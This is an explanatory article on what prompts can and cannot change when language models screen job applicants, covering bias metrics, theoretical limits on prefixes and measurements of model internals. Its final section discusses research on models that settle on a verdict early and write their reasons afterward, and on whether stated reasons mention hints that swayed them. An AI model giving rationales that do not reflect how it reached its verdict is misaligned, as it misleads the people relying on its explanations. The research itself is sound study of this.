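# What prompts can and cannot control when a language model makes automated decisions

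## Prompts in automated decisions, and two things a prompt might change

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one short piece at a time. Organisations use these models to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions for a member of staff to approve, such as which job applicants to interview, what mark an essay deserves, or whether an insurance claim looks sound. Many of these organisations take a model that a technology company has already trained and steer it with a *prompt*. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the organisation's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the details of the case. The *verdict* is the part of the answer that decides the case, such as yes or no, a score or a rank.

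When a model's verdicts look erratic or unfair, the obvious thing to try is rewording the prompt, which takes little effort and affects the next case immediately. Critics object that rewording mostly changes how the answers look, not how the model decides. Judging that objection requires a rough understanding of how a model gets from a case to a verdict.

### From a résumé to a verdict

Suppose a company is hiring a backend software engineer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of résumé screeners, uses such a job. The job requires backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), the database language SQL, and automated testing. The company's prompt contains instructions, the job description and one applicant's résumé, and ends with a request to answer yes (shortlist) or no (reject).

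Software first cuts this text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives 768 or 1,024 numbers per token as typical lengths. The lists then pass through the layers of a neural network, which multiplies and adds them many times over. The numbers it multiplies by are the *weights*. Developers set them during training by having the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights after each prediction so that the right token becomes more likely. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this to tuning hundreds of billions of dials on a very big machine. The weights stay fixed once the company starts screening, but the *activations*, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes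 a particular text, differ from one résumé to the next.

At the end, the network produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For the screener, only two tokens matter much, "yes" and "no", and the simplest way to get a verdict is to pick the more probable one. Jurafsky and Martin describe classification with a language model this way. But many systems draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same résumé can pass on one run and fail on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token.

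The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Companies usually want a *rationale* (the reasons the model writes for its verdict) as well as the verdict, and this loop makes their order matter. A rationale written first becomes part of the input from which the network computes the verdict, so it can affect the verdict, though it may not. It cannot have any influence if the model writes it after the verdict. Reasons that run step by step before the final answer are usually called a chain of thought.

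Roy and colleagues compare six ways to ask a model to assess résumés: a yes-or-no decision, a suitability grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a label of present, absent or unclear for each qualification, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. An *LLM judge* is a model that scores texts or cases, or chooses between them, in any of these ways.

### What an operator can adjust

The company can vary the prompt's wording in four main ways. One is to change the order, by putting the job requirements before or after the résumé, or by asking for the rationale before or after the verdict.

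A *rubric* is a set of written criteria for the model to use in judging a case. For the engineering job, it might list the three skills and what counts as evidence of each. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on such criteria, treats a fixed model and a rubric together as an evaluator, so changing the rubric produces a new measuring instrument even though the model is the same.

The company can also add *exemplars*, worked examples that each show a case and its verdict. The screening prompt in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) tells the model to act as a job-hunting expert, states the task, lists criteria and supplies a few sample résumés before the one to be scored.

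The simplest way to try to influence a model's decisions through a prompt is to give it direct instructions, such as "be strict", "be consistent" or "do not discriminate". The sample prompt in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) gives the model the role of a "neutral evaluator" and lists criteria such as a match between past and future job functions. It also forbids the model, in capital letters, to judge on nationality, disability, religion, gender, race and other protected attributes.

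The company has two alternatives to rewording the prompt. One is *fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model further on cases with the desired verdicts, adjusting its weights until its own verdicts agree. This requires data, expertise, and access to the weights, which the makers of many commercial models do not release. The other is *human review*, in which a person examines the model's verdict and can change it. Human review takes staff time on every case it covers, and it corrects only the errors the reviewer notices.

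### Three senses of "changing the process"

Much of the disagreement over whether a prompt changes the decision process arises because "process" can mean the model's weights, its activations or its decision rule.

A prompt never changes the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a model picks up from a prompt vanishes when the conversation ends. The same network processes the next application, so the company has to send its instructions again. A prompt's effect need not be superficial, though, because fixed weights can compute quite different things from different inputs, just as a calculator can add or multiply with the same circuits.

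Any change to a prompt, even an added comma, alters some of the activations, the numbers inside the network. Every instruction, including a useless one, therefore changes the model's internal processing, so such a change isn't evidence that a safeguard works.

The dispute is about whether a prompt changes the *decision rule*, which is how the verdict depends on the facts of the case. We can test this dependence by changing one fact at a time. For example, we can remove SQL from a résumé and measure how much the chance of a yes drops, if at all, or change only the surname and see whether that chance changes. We can't tell from general facts about weights or activations whether a prompt alters these dependences.

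The *output shape*, as distinct from the decision rule, covers format, length, tone, the order of fields and the overall rate of approval. The approval rate determines how many people get an interview, but it counts as output shape because it can rise or fall while every fact in the résumé keeps the same influence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, is built on this separation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply it to refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. A model that refuses more dangerous requests may have become better at telling dangerous from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything.

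The theory gives each possibility its own number. Let H be the share of qualified applicants whom the screener shortlists, F the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here d′ is the sensitivity, how well the screener separates the two kinds of applicant, and c is the criterion, how strong an applicant must look to be shortlisted. Suppose a screener shortlists 84% of the qualified and 50% of the unqualified, and after a new instruction it shortlists 50% and 16%. d′ is about 1 both times, and only c has changed, from about −0.5 to +0.5. The company will notice that far fewer unqualified people get through, but with equal numbers of both kinds of applicant, the screener is right 67% of the time before and after.

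Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* for evidence that comes in degrees. They plot how often a model says yes against the strength of the evidence and fit an S-shaped curve. The steepness of the curve is the sensitivity, and the point where it crosses one half is the criterion. An instruction that shifts the screener's curve sideways changes how much evidence it needs to say yes, while one that makes the curve steeper increases how much the evidence affects its answers.

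### The paired test

Researchers can observe a model's decision rule by giving it two cases that differ in only one feature and comparing the verdicts. This *paired test* is older than language models. In correspondence experiments, social scientists send employers applications that are identical except for the name and count the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same design to models. For each of 6,007 American job postings, it constructs four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.

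Testing names is not enough, because a screener that shortlists everybody treats all names alike and is worthless. Roy and colleagues therefore set two requirements. First, removing a relevant qualification should never improve the assessment and adding one should never worsen it, and the differences should be large enough to be useful in screening. Second, swapping the name or the order of the résumés should make no systematic difference. To find out what a new instruction does, a tester runs the same pairs under the old and new prompts and checks whether the difference *within* the pairs has changed.

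*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a study of matched résumés, lists several things besides identity that can produce a difference between two profiles: the number of tokens in the name, the wording of the template, edits with no demographic content, and randomness, since identical requests can return different answers. The study repeats some prompts unchanged to measure how much the output varies by itself. It also varies the name, pronouns and descriptive adjectives together, because they occur together on real résumés, so a separate experiment is needed to distinguish the effect of the name and pronouns from that of the adjectives.

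### A worked example with "be strict"

A small constructed example shows how easy it is to mistake a change in the approval rate for a change in the decision rule. The example uses log-odds. The odds of a yes are its probability divided by the probability of a no, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds suit language models because, when softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" equal the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

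Groups A and B are equally qualified. The screener gives applicants from A log-odds of 0.5 and applicants from B log-odds of 0.1, and samples its answers from the corresponding probabilities. The company then adds "be strict" to the prompt, which lowers everyone's log-odds by 2.

| | Original prompt | With "be strict" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds of yes, group A | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Log-odds of yes, group B | 0.1 | −1.9 |
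| Accepted, group A | 62.2% | 18.2% |
| Accepted, group B | 52.5% | 13.0% |
| Gap between the groups | 9.7 points | 5.2 points |
| B's rate divided by A's | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Odds for A divided by odds for B | 1.49 | 1.49 |

The company could announce that the strict prompt had cut bias nearly in half, because the gap between the groups shrank by that much. A lawyer might conclude that bias had increased. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) explains that the dominant American test for adverse impact is the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The original prompt passes at 0.84 and the strict one fails at 0.71. Under either prompt, belonging to group A multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.49, so by the odds ratio, the decisions depend on group as much as before. In hiring tests with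 actual models, a bias measure has also fallen because the model rejected everyone.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommends differences over ratios of any kind, including the odds ratio, because ratios rise sharply when few people are accepted and are easy to misread. The difference in acceptance rates does measure a real disadvantage. With 1,000 applicants from each group, B gets 97 fewer places than A under the original prompt and 52 fewer under the strict one. But the difference shrinks here because the strict prompt accepts fewer people overall. For the narrower question of whether an instruction changed the decision rule, the odds ratio is the right measure because it stays the same when the log-odds of every case shift by the same amount. It works best when calculated for each pair. If applicants within a group differ in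 their qualifications, the odds ratio for the pooled group can change even when the log-odds difference within every pair is constant.

Suppose instead that "do not discriminate" worked as intended and moved both groups to log-odds of 0.3. The screener would accept 57.4% of each group, so the odds ratio would be 1 and the decision rule would no longer depend on group. The overall approval rate would barely change, because it already averaged 57.4%.

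In this example, a paired test that recorded only yes or no could miss the difference between A and B. If the screener always took the more probable answer instead of drawing at random, it would accept every applicant in both groups under the original prompt and reject every one under the strict prompt. The test would find no difference in either condition, although the difference of 0.4 in log-odds would remain and could decide cases nearer the borderline. To detect it, testers need scores or probabilities, or a large and varied set of résumés.

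A prompt change, such as reordering the prompt or adding a rubric, exemplars or an instruction to be fair, works if it makes the verdict depend more on the facts that should matter and less on those that shouldn't, including in cases the operator didn't try beforehand. Testing this requires keeping the model's weights fixed and the cases otherwise identical. A lower bias figure, a tidier rationale or a stricter-looking screener isn't enough to show that the change worked. Where a prompt change fails this test, the safeguard has to come from training or human review.

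## What theory says a prompt can do to a model with fixed weights

Theorists have proved that a prompt can do a great deal while a model's weights stay fixed, but also that there are limits to what it can do. Understanding these results requires a little more detail about the network.

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, stacks of similar blocks that each work in two steps. The first step, *attention*, updates the list of numbers for each token by mixing in a weighted average of other tokens' lists. This is the only step in which one part of the text can affect another. The second step passes each token's list separately through a small network, which begins by multiplying the list by a matrix of weights, W. Theoretical papers usually split the prompt into a *prefix*, the fixed text that the operator puts before every case, and a *query*, the case itself.

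### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) contains the result most favourable to prompts. It shows that adding context to a transformer block has exactly the same effect on the block's output as a small change to the weight matrix W.

The derivation is short. Let a be the output of attention at some token of a résumé when the network processes the résumé alone, and let a + d be the output when an instruction precedes it. The next step computes W(a + d), which is Wa + Wd. To get the same result from a alone, we need a matrix D for which Da = Wd. This one works, provided that a isn't zero:

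$$D = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{|a|^2}, \qquad (W + D)\,a = Wa + Wd\,\frac{a^{\mathsf T}a}{|a|^2} = W(a + d).$$

D has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, $a^{\mathsf T}$. Dherin and colleagues prove that among all matrices that reproduce the context's effect this way, D has the smallest sum of squared entries. The formula above is for a simplified block. Real transformers also have shortcuts that carry a block's input past its computations, and for these models the equivalent change consists of a matrix and an added vector. The vector resembles the function vectors that other researchers have extracted from working models. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with context matched the outputs with patched weights and no context to about one part in a million.

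A small example shows why this differs from fine-tuning. Suppose W has a single row, (2, 1), and that for one résumé a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). The instruction raises the output from 2 to 3, and adding the formula's patch, D = (1, 0), to W has the same effect. For a second résumé, a = (0, 1) and d = (1, 0), so the instruction raises the output from 1 to 3. The first résumé's patch would leave this output at 1, so the second résumé needs a different patch, (0, 2). Fine-tuning has to find one change to W that works for every résumé.

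The patch is also temporary. It describes the context's effect, but the computer never calculates it or writes it into the weights. It differs for every token, including each new token of the answer. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single fixed patch to the patches for up to 100 queries. In a one-layer model, the fixed patch came close to reproducing the context's effect on new queries as well.

The identity holds for every prefix, even in a network with random weights, so we can't infer from it whether "do not discriminate" reduces the influence of a surname. There is some evidence that the implied weight changes can be useful. In the regression experiments, worked examples in the prompt reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in similar directions to those made by fine-tuning.

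### A prompt as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, offer an account of which changes to expect. Training exposes a model to text from many sources, and the best way to predict the next token is to work out which source the current text comes from. An ideal predictor does this by Bayes' rule. It starts with a weight for each possible task τ, according to how common the task was in training, and updates the weights after a prefix s:

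$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau).$$

Its prediction is the average of the tasks' predictions, using these weights. On this view, a rubric followed by a job description is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing.

Genewein and colleagues tested the account on coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal predictions. They trained small networks, including a transformer with one attention layer, on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal prediction is then a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads on the next flip.

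Suppose an operator wants this model to predict a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the only text available is a string of heads and tails. A prefix of one head and five tails brings the predicted chance of heads to 2/8, or 25%, but six heads in a row after that would raise it to 57%. With a prefix of 1,000 flips that includes 200 heads, the prediction is 20.1%, and six heads in a row raise it only to 20.5%.

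The long prefix changes the decision rule. Without a prefix, six heads in a row raise the predicted probability of heads from 50% to 87.5%. After the long prefix, the same six flips hardly change the prediction, although the weights are the same. This example counts against the view that prompts can alter only the shape of the output.

In the experiment, the researchers tried all 64 possible prefixes of six flips. None made the model predict the 20% coin optimally, but a *soft prefix* of the same length did. A soft prefix consists of lists of numbers that go into the network where the lists for tokens would go. Training adjusts these numbers while the weights stay fixed, and they needn't correspond to any token.

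Now suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and that both are equally likely. After six heads in ten flips, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the right prediction is 76%. The model trained on coins of every bias predicts 58%. No string of flips can fix this. After k heads and n − k tails, the weight on a coin with bias θ is proportional to

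$$\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k},$$

which has one peak, at k/n. The operator needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. A prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails puts the peak at 0.5, where neither coin is, and a prefix with mostly heads makes the model wrong about the other coin.

Soft prefixes improved the predictions but never reached the optimum, even at a length of 25. Training all the weights did reach it. In the transformer, LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a low-rank addition to the weights, also reached it.

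Genewein and colleagues derive two limits, and the two-coin case illustrates the first, which applies to targets with several peaks. Evidence usually narrows the range of tasks, so a prefix may be unable to leave the model evenly divided between two of them, even when training covered both. The second limit is that if a task had zero weight in training, Bayes' rule keeps its weight at zero, however long the prefix. This applies only to novel tasks, which require behaviour unlike anything the model learned to predict. A coin with a bias that never came up in training doesn't count as novel, because training included coins with similar biases.

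The first limit has exceptions. If training involved only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a balanced prefix leaves both possible. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that treats its prefix as a program that specifies the desired mixture. They call this artificial, which is true for coin flips, but an operator can write in English "the coin is one of these two, so work out which", and a model trained on English may be able to follow that. It's therefore unclear how far the two-coin result restricts a language model. The limit on novel tasks looks more robust, but it's hard to say which tasks are novel because nobody can list the tasks in a large model's training data.

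### Searching for a text prompt, and choosing its length

Coin flips leave out most of what makes prompts hard to write, such as the huge number of possible wordings. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about prefixes made of ordinary tokens.

The first result is that finding the best prefix is NP-hard. An efficient method for solving an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof takes a logic puzzle and builds a transformer for which a good prefix exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even when the prefix has to work for only one query. It is a worst-case result, so a search may still find a useful prompt for a real model. But an operator who tries 200 wordings without success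 can't, in general, conclude that no wording works.

The theorems on length concern how long the prefix is relative to the answer. Let the answer have n tokens and the prefix about $cn^{d}$, where c and d are constants. The prefix is short if d is below 1 and long if d is above 1. For any given transformer, once the answer is long enough, a short prefix makes almost no difference to the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. As the answer grows, such a prefix makes up a shrinking share of the text that attention averages over, so its effect on later tokens fades.

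This theorem matters little for a screener that immediately answers "yes" or "no", because its answer is a single token. It matters more for a screener that writes a long chain of thought before its verdict, since the instruction to disregard nationality is then far back at the top of the context. Yu and colleagues don't give a length at which the fading becomes serious, and that length would differ between models.

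Very long prefixes have the opposite problem, because they can make the answer depend on the prefix and hardly at all on the query. If two queries have the same length and end in the same token, then with a long enough prefix, any answer the model is likely to give to one is nearly as likely for the other. The theorem assumes that the answer is longer than the query, which is false for a one-word verdict on a two-page résumé. But the proof works by comparing the length of the query and answer with the length of the prefix, so an operator who puts an entire staff handbook before each résumé has some reason to test whether the résumé still affects the verdict. The required prefix length again depends on the model, and it could exceed the longest input the model can accept.

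Yu and colleagues ran a small experiment on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They gave four models no prefix, a request for a strict step-by-step proof, a hint condensed from the problem's solution, or the hints for all 90 problems together. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Prefix | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
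| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Request for a step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The models solved no more problems with the request than without it, although their first mistake usually came later in the answer. This fits the theorem on short prefixes. The rest of the table is weaker evidence about length, because the hints contain the core idea of the solution and would presumably help at any length. With the full list of hints, the models solved 18 to 42 more problems than with no prefix, so they were hardly ignoring the question, though they sometimes applied a hint that belonged to a different problem.

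### How many cases it takes to test a prompt

A prompt that works on the operator's test cases may fail on the next applicant. Yu and colleagues bound this risk too. Let N be the number of test cases, drawn at random from the same source as future cases, L the length of the prefix in tokens, and T the size of the vocabulary. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on the test cases is within ε of the success rate on all cases if

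$$N \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

For a prefix of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 945,000 cases. The constants are loose, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, lowers the number to about 58,000 when applied to every possible prefix at once.

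Either figure would rule out testing for most employers, but both cover the case where an operator picks the best of all possible 100-token texts after seeing the results, which nobody does. An operator who settles on one wording before looking at the test cases needs only about 185 cases by the same inequality. Picking the best of 50 wordings raises this to about 380, and picking the best of 10,000 raises it to about 650. So in practice the number of wordings tried matters more than the length of the one chosen.

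The number of test cases needed does depend on the prefix's length. Yu and colleagues also prove that for some transformer and some source of cases, a prefix can succeed on every test case and fail almost everywhere else. With 100 test cases and the same vocabulary, 38 tokens are enough for a prefix that handles all 100 correctly but fewer than 10% of cases overall. In their construction, the prefix encodes which 100 cases to get right. They conclude that, constants aside, the number of test cases must exceed the number of tokens in the prefix for the results to carry over for every possible model. A sensible instruction in plain English is unlikely to encode test cases this way, but a string of odd phrases that an automatic search has tuned on a small test set might come closer to doing so.

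### Whether a prefix can redirect attention

Researchers also disagree about how prompts work. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix can't change how much weight an attention layer gives one part of the case relative to another. At each token, attention gives every token a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a prefix token takes a share α, all the other weights are multiplied by 1 − α. Suppose that without a prefix the word "SQL" has a weight of 60% and the applicant's surname 20%. If the prefix takes half, they have 30% and 10%, so "SQL" still has three times the weight of the surname.

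Let t be the output of attention without the prefix and v the prefix token's own contribution, which doesn't depend on the case. The new output is

$$t' = (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha v.$$

The prefix scales down the old output and adds a *bias*, a shift in a fixed direction. The case affects only the size of α. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can directly change the relative weights of SQL and the surname.

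This is compatible with the result of Dherin and colleagues, although it looks like the opposite. "Only a bias" and "equivalent to a change of weights" describe the same step, since the difference between t′ and t is α(v − t), which in the simplified block equals the shift d from which they construct their weight change.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny transformers using *prefix-tuning*, which puts learned vectors into every layer and is more powerful than a text prompt or an ordinary soft prefix. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. When the original training covered four tasks, including both sorting orders, a learned prefix could make the model perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

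A prefix could get a deeper model to combine two trained skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurred, which needed a skill the training hadn't covered. In a related test on the counting task, LoRA reached 92% with as many trainable parameters as a prefix that scored 0%, so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of capacity.

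The argument about fixed relative weights strictly covers only one layer whose inputs from the case stay the same. In a deeper network, the bias from one layer changes the inputs to the next, and Petrov and colleagues show that this can change the next layer's attention pattern. They argue that these later effects are still narrower than what fine-tuning can do. The first version of their paper concluded that prompts "cannot" teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns. Genewein and colleagues quote a later wording, which says that prompts "may not be able to" do this.

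Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in larger models in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They tuned a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has seven billion weights, then removed the prefix tokens from the final layer's attention pattern and rescaled the remaining attention weights to add up to 1. The pattern over the remaining tokens had visibly changed. In a second model, with three billion weights, they measured the similarity between the internal activations with and without the prefix, where 1 means identical. Similarity fell from 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors to 0.80 with 64.

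The attention maps come from only two test inputs, and the similarity scores measure activations, which are an indirect sign of attention. The experiments still show that the one-layer result doesn't describe a deep network as a whole, but they don't show that the changes helped. When LLaMA2 had to label the emotion in a comment, with one training example per label, it scored 5.6% with prefix-tuning and 36.2% with LoRA. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor prefix-tuning result to a trade-off that follows from the same formula. When α is large, the prefix outweighs the case, and when α is small, the prefix has little effect.

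The instruction's position may also matter. Petrov and colleagues analyze text placed before the case and leave open whether text placed after it can do more. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) studies a setup in which the prompt's tokens attend to the input, and proves that in a one-layer model a learned prompt can concentrate on the relevant input tokens. In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so an instruction placed after the résumé could in principle work this way, whereas one placed before it has to act through the tokens that follow.

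### From small proofs to a deployed screener

Much of this theory concerns soft prefixes, which are made of learned vectors, while most operators can send only text. Every text prefix corresponds to a soft prefix, so if no soft prefix of a given length can produce some behaviour in a model, no text of that length can either. Showing that a soft prefix can produce a behaviour doesn't show that text can, because most soft prefixes correspond to no text.

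That matters because the most striking results in the field use soft prefixes. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a suitable soft prefix can make even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. The prefix is calculated from the weights and the desired function, so all the information about that function comes from the prefix. A review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), notes that an earlier proof of this kind doesn't establish that anyone could learn such prefixes in practice. Even soft prefixes have limits when the weights are given in advance. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a data set that a certain kind of one-layer transformer can't reproduce with any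 soft prefix, because two of the examples share a token and the fixed weights tie their outputs together.

Counting shows that a short text prefix cannot make a model follow every possible rule. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and a model reads one token and replies with one. There are 27 possible rules from query to reply, and a one-token prefix can select at most three of them. Longer prefixes can select more, but Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of queries, text prefixes of reasonable length cannot steer any transformer to every possible set of answers.

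The theorems also differ in which models they cover. The hardness result and the prefix that works only on its test cases depend on transformers built for the proof, so they may never arise in a commercial model. The limits on short and long prefixes hold for every transformer, but only beyond some length that the theorems don't specify.

It is harder to know whether these limits apply to large models. Genewein and colleagues argue that the limits they describe arise even for an ideal predictor and so hold at any scale. But a larger model trained on more text has more tasks to select from and combine. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and leave large models to future work. Experiments on a sorting model that had never sorted in descending order are weak evidence about a model whose training text includes many job advertisements, appraisals and arguments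 about fair hiring.

If the Bayesian account holds even roughly for such a model, the instruction "judge only the three listed skills" could select a practice the model has already learned, and so change the decision rule itself. Whether it does depends on the model's weights, which none of these theorems describe. In theory, prompting is less promising when a standard exists only in one employer's past decisions, it resembles nothing in the training text, and nobody at the company can put it into words. Worked examples might convey part of such a standard, but fine-tuning is a more natural way to teach it.

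## Measurements inside the model: when the verdict forms and whether the stated reasons produce it

The theorems don't show what a particular trained model does with a particular prompt, but researchers can measure it. One method copies activations from one run of the model and adds them to another to see which carry a prompt's effect. A second interrupts the model partway through its reasoning and forces it to answer. A third inserts something, such as a hint, into the prompt that sways the verdict and checks whether the written reasons mention it.

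### How exemplars act on the activations

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" and ends with "Peru →". A capable model answers "Lima", although the prompt never names the task. The network has to compute something that stands for "give the capital" between reading the examples and producing the answer.

Researchers have located much of it in the attention step. Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which work side by side and each take their own weighted average of the text. For a given task, certain heads matter far more than the others. The sum of their outputs at the last token, just before the answer, is the *function vector*. If researchers erase these heads' activations, the model loses its ability to pick up the task from examples. If they add the vector to the activations of a prompt that has no examples, such as "Kenya →" alone,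 the model can perform the task anyway. In symbols, they replace the activations h in one layer with

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where v is the function vector and α sets its strength. Because the vector works on new inputs with the examples gone, it is a cause of the behaviour and not just a by-product.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how several examples combine into one vector. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on the case and on a single example, and recorded the vector that resulted. After doing this for each example in turn, they fitted the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum:

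$$v \approx w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n.$$

Wang and colleagues used the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, so each weight describes a position in the list of examples rather than a single prompt. On average, the weighted sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the real vectors and had a cosine similarity to them of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. When injected into prompts without examples, the reconstructed vector recovered most of the real vector's effect. These figures come from prompts with 3 to 10 examples and a small Google model, gemma-2-2b.

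The heads don't weigh all examples equally, and with ordinary prompts they mostly favour the last ones. To test whether content matters too, Wang and colleagues mixed in ambiguous examples, two for every clear one. If the task is to capitalise a word, "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits the task of copying, while "river → River" is clear. With this mix, the heads gave more attention to the clear examples. Each token has a *key*, a list of numbers that determines how much attention it attracts, and replacing the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones removed the preference. The preference was stronger when information could pass between the examples, so the model was comparing them to some extent.

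The examples in a prompt change the model's computation by selecting one mapping from input to output over another. This is evidence against the view that a prompt affects only how the answer looks.

Examples in a prompt can still fail to give a screener a sound decision rule. Suppose an employer's prompt shows three rejected applicants who lacked SQL and had an employment gap, and three accepted applicants who had SQL and no gap. These examples fit a rule about SQL and a rule about gaps equally well. Attention can favour examples that distinguish the two rules only if the employer has included some.

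The tasks in these experiments are also much simpler than weighing a résumé. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyze, attention to n examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with an output $y_i$, produces roughly this prediction for a new input x:

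$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

With only one example, the prediction is a multiple of $y_1$ for every new input. A task that swaps two coordinates might have the examples (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). With both in the prompt, the formula gives (0, ½) for the input (1, 0) and (½, 0) for the input (0, 1), which point in the right directions. Averaging the examples into one gives (½, ½) → (½, ½), and the prediction is then (¼, ¼) for both inputs.

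Dong and colleagues predicted from this that injected vectors would fail on certain one-to-one mappings, and found that they did in working language models. Injecting several vectors into prompts that still contained examples improved the results. A function vector therefore captures only part of what examples do. The success of a single vector on capitals doesn't establish that one vector also carries a rule such as "SQL matters, unless the applicant has used a similar language for years".

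### Cutting the reasoning short

Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before they answer. An operator who asks for reasons may worry that the verdict is fixed before the model writes any of them.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a procedure they call forced answer completion to test when a model settles on its answer. They let the model finish reasoning, then went back and cut the reasoning off after each sentence. At each cut, they closed the reasoning, added the opening words of an answer and recorded how the model completed it. This gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives with no reasoning. If every answer in the series is the same, the model would have given that answer even without reasoning.

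Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it reasoned for another 760 tokens on average. At most 32% of final answers differ from the immediate answer, and the share may well be lower, since a model can change its answer and change it back.

But the average covers four very different kinds of task. The table gives the share of queries on which the answer changed, not counting changes that lasted only a few sentences.

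| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 27% | 36% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 77% | 63% | 85% |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 20% | 3% |
| Choosing a software tool | 1% | 0% | 4% |

A plain average of the Qwen3-4B column is 37%, so the headline figure may weight the tasks by their number of queries. Either way, it describes no single task well. When the model had to choose one tool from a list, its reasoning almost never changed the choice. In mathematics, it changed the answer in about three cases out of four, as one would expect, since few people could write down the result of a long calculation before doing it. Even there, about half of the reasoning came after the answer last changed. On three harder sets of problems, including questions from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination,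 the answers changed more often, and between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change.

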